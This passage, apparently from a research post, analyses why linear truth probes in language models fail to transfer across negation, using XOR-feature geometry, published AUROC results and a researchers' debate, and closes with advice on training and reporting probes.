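For negated statements the relevant direction is their difference. If the two are perpendicular, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is (α² − β²)/(α² + β²), which is also the share of the margin left after the flip. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which corresponds to β ≈ 1.6α. The formula then predicts that an affirmative probe will rank negated statements backwards, with an AUROC of about 0.20 if the noise is equal. The probe's AUROC was 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated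 ones, a stronger reversal than predicted. Noise in the two estimated directions may have pulled the measured cosine towards zero, which would explain the gap. A direction averaged over both kinds of statement reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

The balance also changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more, and the probes transferred well. α² − β² predicts these changes of sign. Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in plots of LLaMA-2-13B,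 where the two truth axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then were at right angles, and finally aligned.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer across negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. For difference-of-means probes, the formula is consistent with this, because α and β are properties of the model's activations.

A reversed ranking is stronger evidence of an XOR direction than a drop in accuracy. If v_b overlaps with the probe's weights, flipping b shifts every score by the same amount. This can put many cases on the wrong side of the threshold, but it doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. An XOR term instead shrinks or reverses the gap between the scores of true and false cases.

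Superposition is a rival explanation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition alone can make a probe that is perfect in training fail on new combinations of features, even when the activations contain no products. This happens because features that did not occur together in training can overlap in ways that were absent from the training data. By the paper's estimate, reading a million features linearly, with 100 active at once, takes about 20,000 dimensions, compared with about 920 for a nonlinear method. But if the other features are equally common among true and false cases, these overlaps add the same average amount to both, so they do not explain the backwards ranking of negated statements.

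### A new kind of failure?

Marks thought RAX introduced a new way for probes to fail. Researchers normally worry about features that correlate with a, such as "mentions China" in a dataset where most statements about China are true. Under RAX, a feature b that is constant in training, and so uncorrelated with a, can also make a probe fail. A probe would be safe only if its training data varied in every feature the model represents.

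Shah replied that such failures were plausible without RAX, citing a game in which monsters were almost always present during training but absent in the test, so the agent kept collecting shields it no longer needed. Marks saw this as an ordinary spurious correlation, since collecting shields had gone along with high scores in training. Marks said the new worry would be an agent that came to value "monster present XOR high score". Marks granted that this could also be called a spurious correlation, between a and a XOR b, and Shah agreed that this was exactly the right description.

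The case of negation supports Shah's description. Marks and Tegmark explain the reversed truth axes by a feature such as "close association", which is true of Beijing and China whether or not the sentence contains "not". This feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. They don't mention XOR, but the feature is logically the XOR of truth and negation, so their explanation and the XOR explanation describe the same direction.

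Shah and Marks still disagreed about how bad the problem was. Shah considered RAX clearly false unless features differ in salience, because probes would otherwise fail far more often than they do. Shah noted that the feature a can still outweigh the reversed XOR if v_a is twice as long as v_ab. By the formula, the probe then keeps 60% of its margin. Marks agreed that the low salience of XORs was the main hope, but doubted that anyone could vary the training data enough to control for arbitrary Boolean functions of unwanted features.

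The number of functions is less of an obstacle than Marks feared. If the unwanted features vary independently of a and of one another, and each is true half the time, then every product of a with any of them is uncorrelated with a. Randomising 20 features therefore deals with all their combinations at once, although features that nobody thinks to vary remain a problem.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests probes on a label that is itself an XOR. In one dataset, the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. "Lie" is then the XOR of "false" and "the prompt reverses expectations". A probe trained only on this dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, well below chance. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one, which shows that a shared direction existed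 and that training on the one dataset had failed to find it.

Ying and colleagues also predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98) from a similarity between probe directions that weights each direction by its variance in the test data. This weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data, so it can show that the probes disagree but not whether an XOR is the reason.

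The same ambiguity affects *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which studied probes for whether a model's answer is correct. The probes did worse on new kinds of data, although fresh probes trained on those data still worked. A truth direction of the form v_a + b·v_ab would produce this pattern, but nobody has identified the feature b.

### Training and interpreting probes

Even a few training examples with the other value of b can help, depending on the probe. Suppose that β = α, that the noise variance is a tenth of α² in every direction, and that b is −1 in 10% of the training data, independently of a. The difference-of-means weights then point along v_a + 0.8·v_ab, and accuracy on inputs with b = −1 is only 69%. Linear discriminant analysis reaches 99.5% because the few exceptions increase the variance along the XOR direction within each class, and the method therefore gives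 that direction less weight. Rescaling by variance is thus useful when b varies in the training data, although it is risky when b is constant.

The obvious features to vary are wording, topic, negation and the speaker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, so length and number of turns are also worth varying. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved transfer, mostly to negated statements about Spanish words.

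A probe that transfers well may still read something the model does not use. Marks and Tegmark compared a logistic-regression direction with a difference-of-means direction in LLaMA-2-13B. Both were trained on city statements and were similarly accurate on translations. They added each direction to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "true", on a scale where 1 is its verdict on a true statement. The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13. Ying and colleagues found that steering along the most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along narrower directions improved them.

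Even a probe with perfect accuracy may not be detecting the property it was trained to detect. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning without error, but differences in task format explained all of their accuracy, and interventions showed no link between what the probes detected and how the model reasoned.

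Kutluozen and colleagues recommend reporting a probe's accuracy along with how much of the activations' variance the feature explains and where in the spectrum of principal components that variance lies. An XOR like has_alice XOR has_not would probably score near 100% on accuracy but low on the other two measures. A feature with low scores can still be useful, since a model can also rely on directions with little variance.
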